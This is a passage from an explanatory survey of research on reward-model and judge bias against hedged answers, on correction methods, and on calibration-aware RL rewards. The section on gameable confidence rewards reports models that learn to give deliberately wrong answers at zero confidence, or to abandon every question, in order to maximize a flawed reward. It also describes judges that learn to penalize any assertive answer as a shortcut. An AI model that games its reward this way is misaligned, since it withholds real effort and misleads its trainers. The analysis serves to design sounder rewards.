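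Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also contrasted OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Judges can apply a ranked list of outcomes fairly directly. But to grade honesty as a character trait, they would probably need to see how a model hedges over many answers, some right and some wrong, because a single well-placed "I'm not sure" could be luck or something the model says every time.

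## Scoring the substance with the confidence markers held fixed

Many reward models and AI judges give correct answers lower scores when they contain hedges. Developers can try to correct this by editing answers before scoring them, adjusting the scores statistically, retraining the scorer, or changing how a reward model represents hedges internally. The last method has the best evidence. In five reward models, it removed nearly all of the penalty for one common hedge and barely affected general accuracy. Any of these methods can overcorrect. They also suit only the part of a reward that measures correctness, because a score that ignores hedges doesn't reward a model for hedging honestly.

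### Editing the answer first

The simplest method is to have a language model delete the epistemic markers and then score what is left. This is easy with explicit ratings, because deleting "Confidence: 9" doesn't change the answer's claim. Leng and colleagues delete these ratings to get a baseline score in one of their training methods.

The results in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* give an upper limit on what deleting verbal hedges could achieve. The researchers made EMBER's hedged answers by adding phrases to plain ones, so perfect editing would restore the plain ones. On GPT-4's right and wrong answers combined, that would raise GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 76% to 91% and Llama-3-8B's from 54% to 87%. However, GPT-4o would miss a few more of the wrong answers.

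Real editors will do worse, because some markers are part of the claim. "If you roll a fair die, you'll probably get more than 1" is true only with the "probably", since one roll in six comes up 1. Deleting a marker can also reverse the meaning, as when "It seems unlikely that the capital is Nouadhibou" becomes "The capital is Nouadhibou". "Seems unlikely", "it is possible" and "it could be" make up about 21% of the weakeners in EMBER, so an editor that deleted every weakener listed there could change the meaning of many claims.

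A more careful editor would delete phrases about the speaker's knowledge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and keep probabilities that are part of the subject matter. The wording doesn't always show which kind a phrase is. Someone who writes "The painting is probably by Rembrandt" may have forgotten who painted it, or may know that experts disagree, in which case "probably" is part of the right answer.

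Another option is to extract the claim and grade only that. For the question about Mauritania, a language model would extract the city's name from the reply, and a program would compare it with the reference answer without seeing the hedge. This should work well for questions with short answers, though EMBER didn't test it. A long answer has to be split into many claims, and the extractor can drop conditions such as "in most adults". The extractor is also a language model, so it might treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Nouakchott" as containing no answer, which is the mistake extraction is meant to prevent.

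When a judge compares two answers, developers can add the same kind of marker to both without changing the existing text. EMBER includes this condition. The first two columns of figures show the change in accuracy relative to pairs in which both answers are plain.

| Judge | Only the right answer hedged | Both answers hedged | Verdicts that changed when both were hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −30.2 points | +1.9 points | 22.1% |
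| Llama-3-70B | −16.5 | −1.3 | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −19.3 | +3.7 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | −6.6 | −1.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | −5.0 | −0.2 | 2.4% |

Hedging both answers removes almost all of the bias against the right one, but it doesn't make the weaker judges reliable. Llama-3-8B still changed more than a fifth of its verdicts, though the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Some of those changes may come from unequal hedges. The researchers drew the phrases at random from a list, so "it is possible" could be paired with "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Using the same phrase in both answers might help.

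Adding a hedge is also safer than deleting one. The researchers had to correct only about 2% of GPT-4o's insertions by hand in the question-answering part of EMBER, and about 4% in the part with pairs. But adding or deleting phrases does little to change the tone of an answer that sounds assertive throughout.

### Adjusting for hedges in a ranking

Leaderboards that rank models by pairwise votes can leave the text alone and estimate how much hedging affects the votes. The usual way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

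P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + γ(h_A − h_B))

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models, h_A and h_B are the numbers of hedges in their answers, and γ is the effect of one extra hedge. The leaderboard fits γ and all the θs jointly to the votes, then ranks the models by θ alone.

Suppose one model puts a single hedge in half its answers and its rival never hedges. The first model wins 50% of the votes when it doesn't hedge and 40% when it does, so it wins 45% overall and looks weaker. The regression shows that the models are equally strong and that each hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.41 points. If the first model had hedged every answer, it would have won 40% of the votes, and the data would not show whether the hedges or the quality of its answers caused the low share.

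The method has a more serious problem when hedged answers really are worse, as they were in *Wrong with Confidence*. Voters who cared only about correctness would then produce a negative γ, and the adjustment would give back the points a hedging model had lost for its errors. Adding correctness to the regression would help, but it requires an answer key, which many leaderboard prompts don't have.

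A single γ can also be right on average but wrong for particular prompts, as has happened with a correction for length. Fein and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts the effect. Five reward models scored 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to rank, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. A correction for hedging could easily fail in the same way, because reward models penalize hedges much more on maths questions than on general knowledge.

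The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses regression to adjust for length, but it's not clear that any leaderboard adjusts for hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer corrects a reward model for one feature, neither this version of AlpacaEval nor Chatbot Arena reports what happens to the others. The paper recommends tracking confidence, length and sycophancy.

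### Retraining the scorer

A developer who can train the scorer can train it directly to ignore confidence markers. The cleanest training pairs contain the same answer with and without a marker, labeled as a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each version, as if raters had split evenly, so the loss is lowest when both versions get the same score. These pairs need no answer key, because the tie label is correct whether the answer is right or wrong.

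Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, took a different approach that they call bias-aware training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the worse answer in ordinary preference pairs to add a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone, and then check that the better answer was still better. In one example, the prompt is "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, while the rewritten worse one says the result is "undoubtedly" 666. To score well on such pairs, a judge has to prefer the right answer to one that sounds surer.

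For reward models, the researchers replaced the usual pairwise loss with one that compares the better answer with both bad ones at once. In its simplest form it is

−log [ exp(r(c)) / (exp(r(c)) + exp(r(w)) + exp(r(w′))) ]

where c is the better answer, w is the original worse answer and w′ is its rewritten version. Judges that write out their verdicts first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct verdicts and proper formatting.

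The table gives results for two judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is again the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the misleading features are added.

| Judge | Training data | BSR | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Reward model | With biased answers added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
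| Judge with written verdicts | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Judge with written verdicts | With biased pairs added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The training cut the BSR by roughly half or more. But these figures pool all the biases that apply to each judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report separate results for assertiveness only for judges without this training, so the gain on assertiveness could be larger or smaller than the average. The assertiveness training data also had some faults. Two people checked 14 of the assertive rewrites and found that GPT-4o had added the intended tone in 12 and that the better answer was still better in 13.

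The researchers compared their method with OffsetBias, an earlier training set that adds answers with more general kinds of error. A reward model trained on that data still had a BSR of 29.6%, so targeting specific biases in the training pairs seems to matter. They also describe RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs chosen on causal grounds to stop irrelevant features from predicting the winner.

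More of this data isn't always better. With one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, the RewardBench accuracy of the judge with written verdicts fell only from 80.4% to 79.7%. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, it fell to 75.2%, and the BSR was no lower than before (11.9%).

The last column of the table shows a warning sign: after bias-aware training, both judges did better on the biased pairs than on the originals. In the pairs that test assertiveness, the researchers gave the assertive tone to the worse answer, so a judge could score well by penalizing assertive answers regardless of their content. Training reinforces this shortcut because GPT-4o added the tone only to worse answers in the training pairs. If the more assertive answer is labeled worse in every pair, increasing the penalty for assertiveness always lowers the training loss.

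A less worrying possibility is that the Gemini check that removed doubtful pairs from the benchmark left biased pairs that are easier to judge. A test in which the *better* answer is the assertive one would help show whether this is the case. Adding such pairs, or the tied pairs described above, to the training data would also remove the shortcut.

### Removing the hedge inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes the score from it. If hedging shifts the list in roughly the same direction each time, a developer can find that direction and remove it from the list.

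To find it, the researchers took between 500 and about 1,200 questions from each question set and worded the same answer in two ways, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" and with "The answer is…". They recorded the model's last internal representation of each version, averaged the hedged ones and the direct ones separately, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the direction p. For any new answer with representation h, the corrected representation is

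h_new = h − α(pᵀh)p

Here pᵀh measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. For verbal hedges, the researchers set α to 1, which removes the whole component. The model then computes its score from h_new as usual.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers instead of thousands, and let p be (0.6, 0.8). The direct answer's representation is (1.4, 0.2) and the hedged answer's is (2, 1). The direct answer's component along p is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, and subtracting 1 × p leaves (0.8, −0.6). The hedged answer's component is 2, and subtracting 2 × p also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two representations are now identical, so they must get the same score.

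Real hedges vary in how far and in what direction they shift the representation. But p is computed from the average shift, so setting α to 1 makes the average difference between the hedged and direct versions used to find p exactly zero. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so their average penalty for hedging on these examples also disappears. It is still unclear whether this carries over to new answers.

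It did for the other questions in the same four question sets. The percentages are simple averages over the sets.

| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
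| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

More surprisingly, the corrected models still responded to hedges. They tended to favor plain wording when they had ranked the answers to a question correctly and hedged wording when they had ranked them wrongly, which is close to the conditional standard. When the ranking was correct, they scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 65% of the time on average, down from 92% before the correction. When it was wrong, they did so only 40% of the time, down from 81%.

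It's not clear why this happens. One guess is that a hedge also makes the rest of the answer count for less. Once the general penalty is gone, a hedge might pull every score towards the middle, lowering the scores of answers the model rates highly and raising the scores of those it rates poorly.

The correction had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues report an average of 70.1% both before and after the correction, although their figures for the five individual models average 69.8% after it. Their statistical test rules out only a loss of more than five points. DeBERTa, already very weak on this benchmark, lost the most, falling from 26.4% to 24.2%.

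The researchers found the direction using a single phrase, so it might not have captured hedging in general. They looked at 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed the winning answer, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The correction therefore seems to affect other expressions of doubt, though the difference is modest.

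Ranking accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores. In one Skywork model, the correction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. In RLHF, that is like roughly quadrupling β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer who swapped in the corrected reward model and changed nothing else would get much weaker training, and might wrongly conclude that the correction had preserved hedges.

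### When a correction goes too far

Correcting a reward model's bias can overshoot, as the example of length shows. Older reward models tended to favor long answers, and developers have since curated their training data to remove that preference. To test the result, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems and paired a wrong answer with either a right answer of about 170 words or the same right answer padded to nearly 480. The table shows how often the right answer won, and how often the padded one won after they removed a direction for length.

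| Reward model | Short right answer | Padded right answer | Padded, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the older model, favored padding so strongly that it appeared to be good at maths. The four newer models penalized padding so heavily that they often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to efforts to remove the old bias. On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so the overcorrection may be limited to padding or to maths.

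Training a scorer too hard against the penalty for hedging could also make it score answers higher whenever they start with "I'm not sure". A model trained on that scorer would learn to hedge even on facts it reliably gets right.

A correction can also remove useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues applied their method to the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", using a direction for each label and varying the strength α. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model favored and whether it could rank the answers correctly, with higher values being better.

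| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal (α = 1) doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which were the best calibrated before it. At α = 1.5, almost no correlation remained for any of these models. Above 1, the formula subtracts more than the whole component, so whatever used to raise the score along that direction now tends to lower it.

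Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may simply be too strong, in which case reducing it fixes the problem. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, in which case removing it does harm at any strength. They suggest trying several strengths to tell which applies. The correction seems to have been too strong for AllenAI's model, which improved at a strength of 0.5 but got worse at 1. Skywork-Llama-8B barely improved at any strength, which suggests that its preference for "high" was mostly justified.

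Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token in the answer. They ran the training four times at each penalty setting. At the highest setting, a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

| Measure | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
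|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model somewhat more confident, much less accurate on open questions, and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers note that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges take up words. That plausibly explains the higher confidence, but the experiment measured stated confidence rather than hedging, so it provides only indirect evidence that hedges disappeared.

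Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, even though this reward model heavily penalizes verbal hedges. So training with a biased reward model doesn't always make a model express more confidence, at least in a short run with a small model.

A benchmark of fixed answers could easily have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can reliably tell a correction that worked from one that overshot or shifted the bias elsewhere, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that have identical benchmark results and differ only in the model being trained, and the training turns out differently in each. Developers therefore have to look at the answers a model produces when it is optimized against the corrected score. The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came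 with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

That includes Fein and colleagues' projection. The two papers share authors, so this is partly self-criticism. The projection for length has been partly tested this way. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, it improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for AllenAI's. The projection for hedges has passed tests only on fixed answers, so nobody knows yet how much a model trained with it would hedge.

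### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Answer key | Main risk of losing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting markers | An extra model call for each answer | Not needed | Changes claims that include a probability |
| Extracting the claim | An extra model call for each answer | Needed to grade the claim by program | Drops reasons and conditions |
| Equalizing markers | An extra model call for each answer | Not needed | Hides differences in honest doubt |
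| Adjusting a ranking | Counting hedges and fitting one more variable | Needed to separate hedging from errors | Gives credit for wrong answers |
| Retraining on tied pairs | New pairs and a training run | Not needed | Teaches the scorer to ignore useful hedges |
| Retraining on assertive worse answers | Rewriting, checking and a training run | Needs to know which answer is better | Can create a bias against certainty |
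| Projection | About 500 to 1,200 pairs for each question set, then almost nothing | Not needed | Removes whatever else lies along the direction |

For factual questions with a reference answer, extracting the claim looks like the best choice in principle, because the grader can compare the claim with the reference answer without seeing the hedge. The weak point is the extractor, but it is easy to test by running it on the same answers with and without hedges.

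For open-ended answers scored by a reward model, the projection takes little enough compute to try first. It requires access to the model's internals, so it won't work with a judge available only through a company's interface. For comparisons by such a judge, equalizing the confidence markers is probably the safest option. A developer can check the judge by swapping the markers between the two answers in each pair and counting how many verdicts change.

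Retraining the scorer takes the most work, but it can correct for a confident tone that runs through a whole answer and is hard to delete phrase by phrase. The training set should include assertive answers that are better than the alternatives, so that the scorer can't do well by giving low scores to every assertive answer.

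## Rewarding confidence only when the answer is right

A reward can teach a model when to express doubt only if it depends on both the model's stated confidence and whether its answer is right. Training methods that check answers against a key have greatly reduced calibration error on short questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Methods that work without a key are weaker or less tested. Most of this work trains models to state their confidence as a number rather than to express it in the wording of their answers.

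### Letting the reward model decide

Leng and colleagues found that reward models score an answer higher when it comes with a high confidence rating. They developed two corrections that don't require an answer key.

The first, *PPO-M*, retrains the reward model. The researchers took existing preference pairs, added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and attached both a random high rating and a random low rating to each answer. The loss for each pair is

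−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term is small when the chosen answer scores better with a high rating, and the second is small when the rejected answer scores better with a low one. Suppose a reward model scores the two answers the same, except that it adds d points for a high rating. Its loss is −log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d), which is lowest when d is zero, so training removes the bonus. The loss doesn't compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the researchers fine-tuned existing reward models instead of training new ones.

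The second method, *PPO-C*, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains. It deletes the stated confidence, has the reward model score the bare answer, and calculates

r_new = r + w(r − r_avg)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare answer, r_avg is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Leng and colleagues set w to 2. With a running average of 1, the rewards are:

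| Score of the bare answer | Reward if the model states 90% | Reward if it states 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

High confidence raises an answer's score if that score was above average and lowers it if it was below average. An answer with no stated confidence is treated as having a confidence of 0.5, which leaves its score unchanged.

The next table gives simple averages over the six test datasets when the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning.

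| Model | Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO-M | 0.37 | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO-C | 0.33 | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary PPO | 0.40 | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO-M | 0.33 | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO-C | 0.35 | 55.1% |

Both methods reduced calibration error and barely changed accuracy or scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability. But an error of 0.33 is still very large, and the ratings remained poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama's average AUC was 0.55 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Mistral, PPO-M lowered AUC from 0.54 to 0.52. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lower confidence in general.

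A version of PPO-M for models trained directly on preference pairs did better. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.61. Ordinary training on the same extra pairs reduced the error only to 0.32.

The main weakness of both methods is that they treat a high reward as a sign of correctness. "Chosen" means only that somebody preferred the answer, and a persuasive wrong answer can easily score above average. If it scores 2 in the PPO-C example, the model gets 2.8 points for being 90% sure of a mistake. The running average is also a problem because it mixes scores from different prompts, and a reward model's scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt. If all the answers to some type of question happen to score high, PPO-C rewards confidence in all of them.

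Neither method gives a model much reason to say "60%". The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average gets the most reward by claiming complete certainty. PPO-M has a similar problem. If one kind of answer is chosen 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.41 points higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, so the language model gets the most reward by always giving the high rating. Both methods push confidence to the correct side of the midpoint, but their rewards aren't proper scoring rules.

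### Checking the answer against a key

When there is an answer key, the reward can use the truth instead of a reward model's opinion. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. This is the Brier reward with a point for correctness, which pays best on average when the model gives its likeliest answer and its true confidence.

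The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state its confidence. One set of experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model saw many questions it ought to be unsure about.

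| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its AUC was 0.69, against 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness, whose stated confidence was therefore no better than chance at identifying its mistakes. On maths problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy (72.7%, against 72.9%).

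Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model answered without the analysis, its HotpotQA calibration error rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results are much weaker on unfamiliar questions, where the error of 0.21 is about half the base model's but still large. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

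*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic scoring rule instead. The reward for an answer given with confidence c is ln(c) if it is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, with c kept slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the reward finite. As with the Brier term, the average reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right, but the penalty for near-certain wrong answers is much larger. The table shows the average reward for a model that is right 60% of the time.

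| Stated confidence | Brier term, −(c − y)² | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| 99% | −0.39 | −1.85 |

The logarithmic rule gives no extra reward for being correct, so a model could earn the best possible reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting no confidence in the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by having the model answer first, freezing the answer, and training only the confidence that followed. They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA trivia questions and also tested it on two kinds of question it hadn't trained on.

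| Questions | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

Developers need both measures because one can improve without the other. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error didn't improve, but the model's confidence became a better indicator of which answers were right.

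Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA. The two methods had calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, close to the 0.35 of the model with no confidence training. The comparison with Rewarding Doubt was uneven because it had trained on TriviaQA's answer key, and the other two methods don't use one. Still, it gives some idea of how much an answer key improves calibration.

RLCR trains the answers and the confidence together, so it can replace an ordinary reward for correctness. Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence, which suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's accuracy but wants its confidence to be better calibrated. The experiments used different models and questions, so they don't show which scoring rule is better.

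Both methods train the model to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. RLCR's checker for HotpotQA required an exact match with the reference answer, and Rewarding Doubt's checker for TriviaQA measured word overlap. A model that often gave right answers in unexpected wording would learn to be less confident in them.

### Which confidence rewards a model can game

Freezing the answer isn't possible when developers want to train accuracy and confidence together, so the reward itself has to make wrong answers unattractive. Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards do. Call the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c f(c), and the reward for a wrong one g(c). Confidence should never lower f or raise g, and honesty should pay best. A model that is right with probability p and says so then earns, on average,

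V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

Let V be the model's expected reward when it states its confidence honestly, and p the probability that its answer is right. If V ever falls as p rises, the model can gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right and stating the lower confidence. Because honest confidence maximizes expected reward, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers at a given stated confidence. To keep V from falling, a right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as stated confidence increases, it's enough to check this at a confidence of zero.

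The RLCR reward passes this test, since f(c) − g(c) = 2c, which is never negative. If the Brier term counts double, the difference becomes 4c − 1, which is negative when confidence is below 25%. On any question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, it then earns the most by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding one point for correctness to the logarithmic rule is worse, because it raises that 50% threshold to about 65%.

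Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards to see whether it would find the loophole. The table shows its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
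| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the Brier reward alone, the model gave up on every question. With the doubled Brier term, it lost more than half its accuracy on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A small logarithmic term did no harm, because it fails the test only at confidence levels below about 0.5%.

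The loophole doesn't always show up. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy barely changed on one set of maths problems but fell to almost zero on another. A developer who tested such a reward on only the first set could easily conclude that it was safe.

Tan and colleagues also show that safe rewards can be derived from an exam. A right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose there are many such exams with different thresholds, and a model answers on every exam whose threshold is below its stated confidence c and leaves the rest blank. If all thresholds count equally, its total is c when the answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) when it is wrong, which is the rule that penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Giving each threshold the weight 2(1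 − t) produces the RLCR reward.

A reward that passes the test can still give poor results in training. The equal-weight rule passes, but on the second set of maths problems it cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%. The theory describes what an ideal learner would do, and real training may not match that.

### When there is no answer key

Many requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so y has to come from another source. A reward model is the obvious choice, but it would first have to favor confidence only when it is justified. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for confidence labels, Skywork-Qwen-8B came closer to doing this, but two other reward models got worse. A stronger correction eliminated Skywork-Qwen-8B's improvement.

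Even that gain isn't quite what is needed for training, because the test compared the favored label with the reward model's own ability to rank the answers. Training on such a score could make a model express doubt on questions where its reward model ranks answers poorly, including questions the model itself answers reliably.

A judge that gives accurate probabilities would be more useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested one built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a maths solution without a reference answer and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. This probability is the average of two runs, which present the two options in opposite orders. A two-parameter correction, fitted on 1,024 labeled solutions from other models, then adjusts it.

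They used this probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training on the answer key. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, so the judge's verdicts must have caused most of the gain. On the solutions written during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying language model used as an ordinary judge.

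The judge did worse on problems that the model usually failed. It gave solutions to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Training on these problems still helped, but apparently less than training with the answer key (74.1% against 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Agnihotri and Kapoor rewarded only correctness and didn't ask the model to state its confidence. A developer could combine the two ideas by replacing y with the judge's probability j in the RLCR reward. The term −(c − j)² is highest on average when c equals the average of j, so the model would learn to report the judge's average probability. On the hard problems, it would learn to state about 28% confidence while being right 17% of the time. The judge therefore needs to be well calibrated on each kind of question, not just on average, because the model would learn to be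 overconfident wherever the judge's probabilities are too high.

Another substitute for the key is the model's own consistency. Liu and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which trains a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The main part of the reward compares each score with how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers repeatedly. The model also has to predict what share of its scores will come close. If three of its four scores do, the share is 0.75. For an answer with above-average scores, training multiplies the extra credit by

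1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

A perfect prediction doubles the credit, while a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75 in this example. The idea is that a model that can judge how well it reports its confidence will also learn to report it better.

The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including maths and science. Their measure of faithful calibration runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated confidence matches consistency perfectly.

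| Model | Before training | Same reward without the self-prediction | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging.

Consistency can be measured without an answer key, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that always names Nouadhibou as the capital of Mauritania would earn full credit for being sure of it. Liu and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for correctness and factual calibration. These require an answer key, so they couldn't be used on a task without one.

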